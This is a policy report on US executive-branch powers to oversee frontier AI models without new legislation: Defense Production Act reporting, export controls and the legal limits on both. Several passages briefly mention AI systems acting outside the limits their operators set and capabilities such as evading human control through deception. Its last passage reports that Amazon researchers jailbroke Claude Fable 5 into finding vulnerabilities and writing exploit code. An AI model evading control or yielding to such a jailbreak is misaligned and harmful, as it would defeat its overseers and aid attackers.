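# AI safety oversight by the US executive branch without new legislation, and the role of independent evaluators

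## Agencies, powers and legal limits

Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The executive branch can still press developers, the companies that train these models, to test them, let outsiders examine them and tell the government when something goes wrong. Some of its means of doing so come from statutes written for other purposes, such as defence production, export control and consumer protection. Others come from the government's purchasing power or from voluntary agreements with companies. Lawyers use the term "existing authority" for a power that a current statute gives the President or an agency.

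Much of the pressure concerns evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what it will do once someone gets round its safeguards. An agency can run these tests itself or use an independent evaluator, an organisation outside both the developer and the government. Some independent evaluators also audit developers, using non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard.

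*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the government would almost certainly need new legislation to set up a full regime for tracking and licensing AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. It also concludes that existing powers could supply parts of such a regime.

### Statutes, regulations, orders and agreements

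A statute binds everyone its text covers and usually sets the penalty for violating it. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power a statute gives it. The rule binds companies as firmly as the statute does if it stays within that power, but a court can strike it down if it doesn't.

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to agencies. It can tell the Commerce Department to use a power that Congress has given it, and how to use it. It cannot give the department a new power over private companies, because making law for the public belongs to Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. In the classic case on the subject, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this even in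 wartime, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

The same test applies to orders on AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report on the training and testing of their largest models, relying on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Without a statute, Commerce could not have enforced that requirement against a company that refused.

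Voluntary agreements have the least legal force. The main current example is the White House Accord, a one-page text on internal controls and external audit that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a company doesn't do so, the government cannot sue it under the Accord.

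| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Whoever the text covers | Congress repeals it, its term runs out, or a court strikes it down |
| Regulation | An agency, under a statute | Whoever the rule covers, within the statute's limits | The agency repeals it through a new rulemaking, Congress overrides it, or a court sets it aside |
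| Executive order | The President | Federal agencies | A President revokes it with a signature |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies and the government | Nobody, unless its terms form a contract | A signatory walks away |

The measures in the lower rows can gain legal force from those in the upper ones. An order can change what agencies require in their contracts, and companies that sign those contracts must comply with them. A statute can also attach a legal effect to a voluntary agreement. For example, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under an agreement that the President has approved in the interest of national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that developers could use that protection to share safety information, or even to agree on a pace for larger training runs.

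### The agencies

Two of the most important agencies are in the Commerce Department and have very different powers. CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026, though CAISI remains the more familiar name. It cannot require developers to provide their models, so it tests those they agree to share. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to defence, and companies that ignore its rules face penalties.

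The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of power grids, pipelines and similar systems defend theirs. Both have expertise in judging what a model can do in a cyberattack, but neither has general power over AI developers.

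The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and can order companies to answer questions. The Department of Justice (DOJ) prosecutes federal crimes and represents the government in court. DOJ also has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, under a memorandum dated 13 October 2026 that it made public on 5 November. The task force resolves overlaps between prosecutors' investigations and recommends enforcement priorities, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. It is also the department's contact point with the similarly named White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SIF).

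"Super Intelligence" in these names means AI in general, however capable. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use the phrase instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

### From the 2023 order to the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces. It called for clearing away policies that act as barriers to American AI innovation and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The 23-page plan came out that July and was about "winning the AI race", a phrase that CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* quotes from it. For more than a year, the administration was mainly interested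 in building AI faster.

Oversight returned in 2026 in a softer form. In March the White House proposed a legislative framework to Congress, and in May the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists both steps. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June then directed agencies to build a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

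Over the summer there was a series of incidents, in which AI systems caused harm or acted outside the limits their operators set. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and argues for strong AI rules, attributes the new mood in Congress mostly to the hacks of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. The administration responded in late September with the Accord. At its launch, the Vice President praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

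Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter names three vice chairs: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants.

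The SIF has 120 days to report to the President on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. But Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, wrote that it began when the SIF adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, which would make the report due on 12 February. At that meeting the members also commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

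None of these accounts describes the SIF as having powers of its own. It coordinates officials who hold powers in other posts, most clearly Ferguson at the FTC. Its leaders have told AI companies that they will not tolerate late notice of incidents, but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The charter does include the question of whether the law should require developers to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. STL.News also expected the group to consider how the government could respond better to such incidents using existing authorities.

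### The promised survey of applicable laws

At a conference in California on 4 November, Michael said that "in the next week or two" the SIF would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that the purpose was to give the public confidence in the companies. Michael warned that otherwise 535 legislators might write something "that could kill the industry".

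No such survey had appeared in news coverage by 4 December, though the SIF may have released one with little publicity. The closest thing to it was the guidance the Department of Justice (2026) announced on 3 December on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memo and does not connect it with Michael's promise.

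Under the memo, long-standing law applies to AI as it does to any other product. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make the company criminally liable, and prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. A company should be able to explain what its systems have permission to do, how it tracks risks, and how managers learn of incidents and respond. The memo also cites the Accord on internal controls, so a pledge that no court would enforce may still influence a decision to prosecute. The memo covers only one department's enforcement work, which is a small part of what Michael described.

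In the absence of an official list, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* is a useful substitute, though it predates the revocation of the 2023 order. It ranks the powers by likely usefulness. The highest-ranked are the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's consumer protection powers. The lower-ranked are emergency powers over communications, reviews of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and statutes on biological and chemical weapons. The memorandum is deliberately over-inclusive. It gives no estimate of the odds that a lawsuit against any of these uses would succeed, because so much would depend on how an agency went about it.

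### Why Congress and the President matter to executive powers

In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. *United States* (Tam) describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluation before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None of these bills had become law by late November.

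A Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. 80,000 Hours thinks this is probably possible for AI legislation. A veto is the harder obstacle because the President opposes binding rules. Overriding it requires 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote. On the current count, Democrats are 11 short in the Senate and as many as 31 short in the House.

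The President can use executive powers without any of those votes, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants oversight before 2029. But the same President would veto the bill, and he can decline to use these powers or use them lightly. His successor can also drop what he began. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a related complaint about the SIF when she told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

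Still, the existing powers are worth knowing in detail. The administration has already moved somewhat from its 2025 position, and Michael's remark about 535 legislators suggests one reason, which is that visible executive action may weaken the case for a statute. Congress can also use hearings, subpoenas and the budget to put pressure on the administration. 80,000 Hours names proper funding for CAISI as the most obvious thing to bargain for in a spending bill that the President cannot easily refuse. If another shocking incident changed minds in the White House, agencies could act at once under powers they already hold, while a new statute would still have to pass both chambers.

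### Limits that apply to most of these powers

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how agencies make rules. An agency that wants to bind companies must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, and give reasons for the final rule that answer the serious objections. A court can set aside a decision that it finds arbitrary. In 2020 the Supreme Court did this to the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end DACA, a programme that shields from deportation people who came to the country as children. The Court accepted that the department could end the programme, but found that officials had not considered keeping part of it or how people had come to rely on it. The Act makes exceptions for military and foreign affairs, contracts and statements of policy. DOJ's December guidance, which in its own words "creates no new legal obligations", falls under the exception for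 policy statements. Guidance and voluntary frameworks are appealing largely because they bind nobody, so an agency can issue them in weeks.

Even a rule made with perfect procedure needs a statute that supports it, and since 2024 courts have deferred less to agencies on whether a statute does. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading themselves. In that case, a federal agency had required herring boats to carry observers and pay for them. The statute allowed the observers but did not say who should pay in that fishery. An agency that wanted AI developers to pay for outside evaluators could face much the same argument. *Loper Bright* still allows a statute to expressly give a choice to the executive.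 The Defense Production Act, which lets the President gather information by whatever means he deems necessary or appropriate to administer it, may be one such statute.

Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court also requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation from coal towards cleaner sources. The Court held that the section did not clearly authorise a change of that size. A licence requirement for every new frontier model, based on general language about national defence, would invite the same objection. A request for test results would be a much smaller use of power and more likely to survive a challenge. The justices have disagreed about how far the doctrine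 applies to national security, which is the basis for many of the stronger powers over AI.

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. In 2012, at the direction of Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule on minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies had to trace certain metals in their products, and some had to declare publicly that those products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court struck down the compelled declaration in 2014, and again on rehearing in 2015, but left most of the reporting duty in place. The case suggests that an agency is safer legally if it asks an AI developer for facts, such as the results of a named test, than if it makes the developer publish a verdict that its own model is dangerous. Confidential reports to the government probably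 carry less legal risk than public ones, though courts have not settled the point for AI.

The Paperwork Reduction Act can delay an agency's request for information by months. It applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies within a year, even if answering is voluntary. Before asking, the agency must take public comment and then get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies. If it skips this process, it cannot penalise anyone for not answering. In December 2020 the FTC sent orders for information to nine social media and video companies, one fewer than the threshold.

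The regulations under the Act presume that a request to all, or a substantial majority, of an industry involves ten or more persons, which is the threshold for needing approval. This presumption could cover a questionnaire to all frontier developers, even though there are few of them. An agency that wrote only to the six signatories of the Accord might therefore have to seek approval or show that the industry really is that small. The Act does not cover intelligence activities or investigations of particular companies, which gives agencies a reason to frame their requests as one or the other.

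### Four questions for any power

Powers that look alike in a press release can differ a great deal in law, and four questions bring out the differences.

1. Whom does it reach? A contract term reaches only companies that sell to the government, while an export rule can reach a developer that has never had a federal customer.
2. What can it compel? A power to demand documents does not include a power to run tests on a model, still less to delay its release.
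3. What procedure comes first? A voluntary agreement can begin on the day of signature, but a regulation may need a year of notice, comment and revision, and a questionnaire may need approval of its own.
4. How is it enforced or undone? The answer covers both the penalty for a developer that refuses and the ease with which a court, Congress or the next President can take the power away.

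## Compelled reporting under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could get what it needed from industry for the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive. Title I covers priority contracts, Title III covers subsidies and loans, and Title VII contains general provisions. These include the power to demand information, which President Biden used for AI in 2023.

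All of these powers must serve the "national defense", but Congress has widened the definition of that phrase several times. Mehra explains in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025) that the original definition covered only military and atomic energy programmes. The current definition also covers energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems.

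### Priority contracts and voluntary agreements

Under Title I, the President can require a company to fill a defence-related order before its other orders. Commerce Department regulations put "DX" orders before "DO" orders, and both before ordinary business. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used this power to get masks and ventilators sooner. In an emergency, an agency could use it to secure computing power for its own tests of a model.

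Title I is much less useful for making a developer disclose information or withhold a model. It does let the President allocate scarce materials, and *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* outlines a scheme in which AI chips would go only to companies that met BIS licensing requirements. The memorandum calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. No President has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the scheme would probably face a major questions challenge.

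Section 708, in Title VII, covers voluntary agreements that protect companies from antitrust suits. A federal official must sponsor the agreement and certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose.

President Trump invoked the section in June 2026 so that weapons makers could work together on shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official leading the effort, said he had been working on it since around September. An agreement can therefore take most of a year even when the government and the industry both want it. The signatories of the White House Accord would face the same process if they wanted protection for joint actions such as delaying releases. A developer can decline to join such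 an agreement.

### What section 705 compels

Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony.

A 2012 executive order delegates this power to the Commerce Department, where BIS mostly uses it to survey industries that matter to defence. BIS last assessed the AI sector in 1994, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It still routinely surveys other industries. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations on what holds back 3D printing for defence, Newsroom America reported.

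The Act ties the power to national defence in two ways. Under the general rule, the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act, whose powers all serve the national defence. In 2003 Congress added a more direct basis by allowing industry studies "assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". An agency that relies on the 2003 wording probably doesn't need to show that it is planning a priority contract or a subsidy.

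Before an agency uses this power, a competent official must also define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. Under the second condition, AI developers that have shared test results with CAISI could argue that the Commerce Department already has the data it is requesting. BIS would then have to explain what the voluntarily shared results left out.

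If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. General sentencing law can raise the maximum fine for a company to $200,000. Even the higher fine is trivial for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the court order and the risk of prosecution for individual executives matter more.

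A company can ask for confidential treatment of its answers. Officials may not then publish or disclose them unless the President determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The protection should make developers more willing to hand over trade secrets, but it also means the public would learn little from a survey. An agency that wanted an outside evaluator to analyse the answers would have to work out whether sharing them counted as disclosure.

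### The reporting duty in the 2023 order

The one attempt to use section 705 on frontier models was section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* reported that the order followed voluntary commitments made in July 2023 by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

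Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. His executive order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, even if they had safeguards against such uses. The order's examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

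The companies had to report on three subjects:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model's weights, the parameters that someone would need to steal to copy the model, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer

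The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

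### The proposed rule of September 2024

By 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department had announced on social media that it had begun requiring reports from developers, but it gave few details. BIS ran a pilot survey that year, and on 11 September 2024 it published a proposed rule that would have made the reporting regular. The rule would have applied to US companies and individuals, and to anyone else located in the United States, whose models or clusters passed a threshold. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies passed a threshold at the time.

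| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences | A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, under way or planned within six months |
| Clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links above 300 gigabits per second |
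| How often | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, with 30 days to answer BIS's follow-up questions |
| Test results | Red-team tests based on NIST's guidance; until then, the company's own tests on the listed dangers | Relevant red-team tests, and the safety measures that the company took |

The order set provisional thresholds, which the Secretary of Commerce could replace. The proposed rule would have required a company that had reported once to update BIS in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. BIS could also have asked for other information on a model's safety and reliability or on risks to national security.

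The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No court ruled on whether the reporting duty was lawful.

The revocation cancelled Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department, but section 705 and the 2012 delegation did not depend on that instruction. BIS could therefore still send developers a survey without a new executive order, although it would be unlikely to do so against the President's wishes.

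### The thresholds applied to one training run

A common estimate of the computing used to train a model is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This is 20% above the threshold, so the developer would have to report. If the developer cut the training data to 40 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold, although the model might be almost as capable.

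The cluster threshold is a speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Training rarely uses a cluster's full speed. At 40% of full speed, a cluster of that size would take about five weeks to complete the larger run. A cluster one-tenth the size could complete the same run in a little under a year, and the developer would still have to report the model even though the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster.

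The compute estimate works best for a single main training run. Developers also train models further after that run, and they may use one model to produce training data for another. The order's interim threshold came with no method for counting this extra work, so a developer near the threshold could have disputed whether it had to report. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, since a better-trained small model can be more capable than a larger one. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

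### Reporting tests and running tests

Section 705 clearly supports a demand for the results of tests that a developer has already run, because the President can require companies to report information they possess. He can also require them to keep records, so BIS could tell them to preserve the results of future tests.

A demand to run a new test has much weaker support, because section 705 does not mention tests. BIS could argue that running a standard test is similar to answering a survey, since surveys often make companies work out figures they did not have, such as how much they could produce in a crisis. But a company can usually work out its production capacity from its own records, whereas a serious red-team exercise can take experts weeks and creates new information.

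Officials would probably fail if they argued that a model's weights are property, and that the power to inspect "premises or property" therefore lets them query the model on the company's own computers. This approach would spare the company from doing the testing, but judges often interpret a word by the words around it, which here include books, records and other writings. Inspecting a machine also does not usually mean operating it for the inspector's own experiments. Section 705 provides no basis for delaying a release until a model passes a test.

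The 2023 order required companies to report test results, but its wording did not clearly compel them to test. Until NIST published its guidance, a company had to report results from "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so one that had conducted none had no results to report. The clause on tests based on NIST's guidance was less clear, but it too is easier to interpret as a duty to report. Some accounts describe the order more broadly. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, write that Biden relied on the Act to require tests of AI models, and Mehra refers to the order's "testing and reporting requirements".

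An agency can still create pressure to test by asking whether a developer has tested a model for a particular danger and, if not, why not. Lying in response would be a crime, and few companies would want the government to have a written admission that they never checked for a danger that later caused an incident.

### The dispute over the 2023 order

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls two early objections to the order legally dubious: that the Act is about production and not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. The text of section 705 supports this judgement, because a duty to report does not restrict what a company makes and the section does not require an emergency.

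The memorandum expresses more doubt about the duty's indefinite length. Earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas Biden wanted companies to keep reporting. The memorandum also notes that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected to collecting industrial data in peacetime as an intrusion into business owners' lives. Bush's view is not binding, and Congress has since expressly authorised industry studies, but there is still little precedent for permanent reporting.

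Mehra makes a more detailed case against the order. She argues that the information must help secure goods and services for the national defence, whereas Biden was worried about bias, job losses and other social harms. She adds that AI was not in short supply, and that the reports seemed more useful for writing future regulations than for supplying the military. She thinks the cost of the reporting duty and the political interest in AI could also trigger the major questions doctrine.

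The social harms she cites come from the order's opening sections, which set out its general aims. Section 4.2's own stated purpose was to verify that "safe, reliable, and effective AI" would be continuously available, including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS made the connection to defence clearer in its proposed rule, explaining that defence companies were building these models into military equipment and that the government needed to know whether the models were dependable and secure. The 2003 wording also does not limit industry studies to shortages.

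Mehra's objection is still good against some possible questions. For example, a survey about AI's effect on hiring would have little to do with defence. Red-team results on biological weapons are a harder case because they matter for homeland security, which is part of the Act's definition of national defence, but reveal less about what industry can supply.

She would also require a concrete link, or "nexus", between any new order and defence capabilities, along with specific threats and tangible defence needs. For the nexus she relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 case in which an appeals court ruled against President Clinton's order about federal contractors. The court did so because the order conflicted with federal labour law, so the case supports a strict nexus test less strongly than she implies. An agency would still be wise to meet her conditions, because doing so would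 make a survey easier to defend.

Mehra suggests that Trump could lawfully require developers to evaluate their models for defence against hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on military networks. That goes further than section 705 seems to allow, and she does not identify a provision that would let him compel those evaluations. An order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries would fit section 705 better, and she expects that courts would defer to it.

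Ball and Frazier were writing about a different plan, which would give the government access to new models before release. They argue that the Act contains no clear basis for compelled vetting, and that Title VII is a "potpourri" of provisions with a marginal role. They are probably right about vetting, but their argument is much weaker against a survey, because they accept that Title VII lets the Commerce Department gather information and assess the industrial base.

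### A worked example

Suppose BIS decides to survey five frontier developers whose models the military uses. It would justify the survey by saying that defence agencies increasingly depend on these models and need to know whether they are secure, reliable and replaceable. A senior official would put this purpose in writing. Staff would then check what CAISI, the NSA and other agencies already know, and leave out any question those agencies could answer from their data.

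The survey might ask:

1. Which models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations do you supply to defence agencies or their contractors, and which do you plan to train in the next six months?
2. Who can copy the weights of these models, and has anyone tried to steal them in the past year?
3. What tests have you run for cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons, and behaviour outside the limits an operator set? Please attach the methods and results.
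4. Which outside organisations ran or checked these tests, and what access did they have?
5. If you have not tested for one of the dangers in question 3, why not?
6. If an incident forced you to withdraw a model, how soon could you give defence customers a replacement?

BIS could allow 30 days for answers, as it proposed in 2024 for follow-up questions. The survey would explain how to request confidential treatment. BIS might need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

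A developer that objected would most likely challenge question 3. It could refuse to answer and, when the government went to court, argue that tests on biological weapons have nothing to do with military supply or that CAISI already has the results. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency's demand for information is valid if the agency has the authority to make it, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. Questions 1, 2 and 6 would very probably pass this forgiving test because they concern the security and continuity of defence supplies. Questions 3 and 4 would probably pass too if BIS explained why untested behaviour makes a model less dependable for the military. Question 5 is more open to challenge because it requires reasons instead of records, but a company could answer it in a few sentences.

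If BIS's reporting order also required developers to run a new test, that would give them their best argument against the order and could delay their answers to everything else. BIS would do better to request the test separately and make it voluntary.

### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. One lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and another covered parts of October and November 2025. Congress later extended the Act to 30 September 2026.

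The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026) also extended defence production powers (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). In the bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the extension of the Defense Production Act comes straight after provisions that run to 11 December 2026, and it almost certainly has the same end date. The Act was therefore in force in early December, with about a week left. The administration was still relying on it in October, when it announced that it would use the Act's funding to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

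Congress could extend the Act again in a year-end package. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists the most likely budget outcomes as full-year funding, another stopgap into January or March 2027, or a mixture of the two. Congress could also extend the Act through the annual defence bill, as it did in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* covers H.R. 7688, a separate bill to overhaul the Act, but a short extension would be much easier to pass in the time left.

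If the Act lapses, agencies can't issue new priority contracts. Companies must still carry out existing ones, and they keep their legal protection for doing so, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains. Section 708, on voluntary agreements, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

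The effect on section 705 is less certain. The section is not on the list of permanent provisions, but its text lets the President obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A developer could argue that the whole section expires with the rest of the Act. The government would reply that this would make the two-year phrase pointless, and courts try to avoid such readings. Even if the government won, the information would have to help administer what was left of the Act, mainly old contracts and voluntary agreements. A new survey of AI developers would be much harder to justify.

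The timing of a survey would matter too, because section 706 of the Act preserves court cases over liabilities and offences that arose before the expiry date. A company that missed a deadline on 10 December could still be taken to court in January. But if BIS sent a 30-day survey in early December and the Act lapsed before the answers were due, a company that ignored it could argue that it had not broken the law.

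## Export controls and emergency economic powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date. In June 2026 the department used it against two of Anthropic's models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

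### How a licence requirement works

BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which list more than 3,000 items that need a licence, in many cases only for certain countries. The regulations also restrict exports based on the buyer or the use. For example, an unlisted item can still need a licence if the exporter knows it will help someone build missiles.

BIS can change these rules quickly because the Act exempts it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. It does not have to take public comments first, and a company cannot challenge a decision in court as arbitrary. The company has to argue that BIS exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder to prove.

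An "is informed" letter is faster still. BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item, buyer or use, and the requirement applies as soon as the letter arrives. The U.S. Code (2023) lets the Secretary of Commerce inform people of a licence requirement "individually by specific notice". BIS does not publish these letters, and they do not bind competitors that sell the same thing. In August 2022 BIS used them to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence, and in October it published a rule for the whole industry. Letters often come before public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

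Export controls also apply to some transfers inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residency, the regulations treat this as an export to China. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule matters a great deal to AI developers because they employ many foreign researchers.

The regulations generally do not cover software that is available to the public without limits on sharing it. As *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains, BIS therefore cannot use them to restrict free and open-source software. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and share, BIS probably cannot use the regulations to restrict that model.

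### The diffusion rule

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025 through the AI diffusion rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in BIS's 2024 reporting proposal. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open one. Most of the rule was about chips, which it rationed by country.

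Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on data centres that National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. The United States therefore had a control on weights in its regulations for almost two years without enforcing it.

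The diffusion rule would have done little to restrict ordinary users, because a chatbot sends them answers while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners that defend computer systems.

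Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

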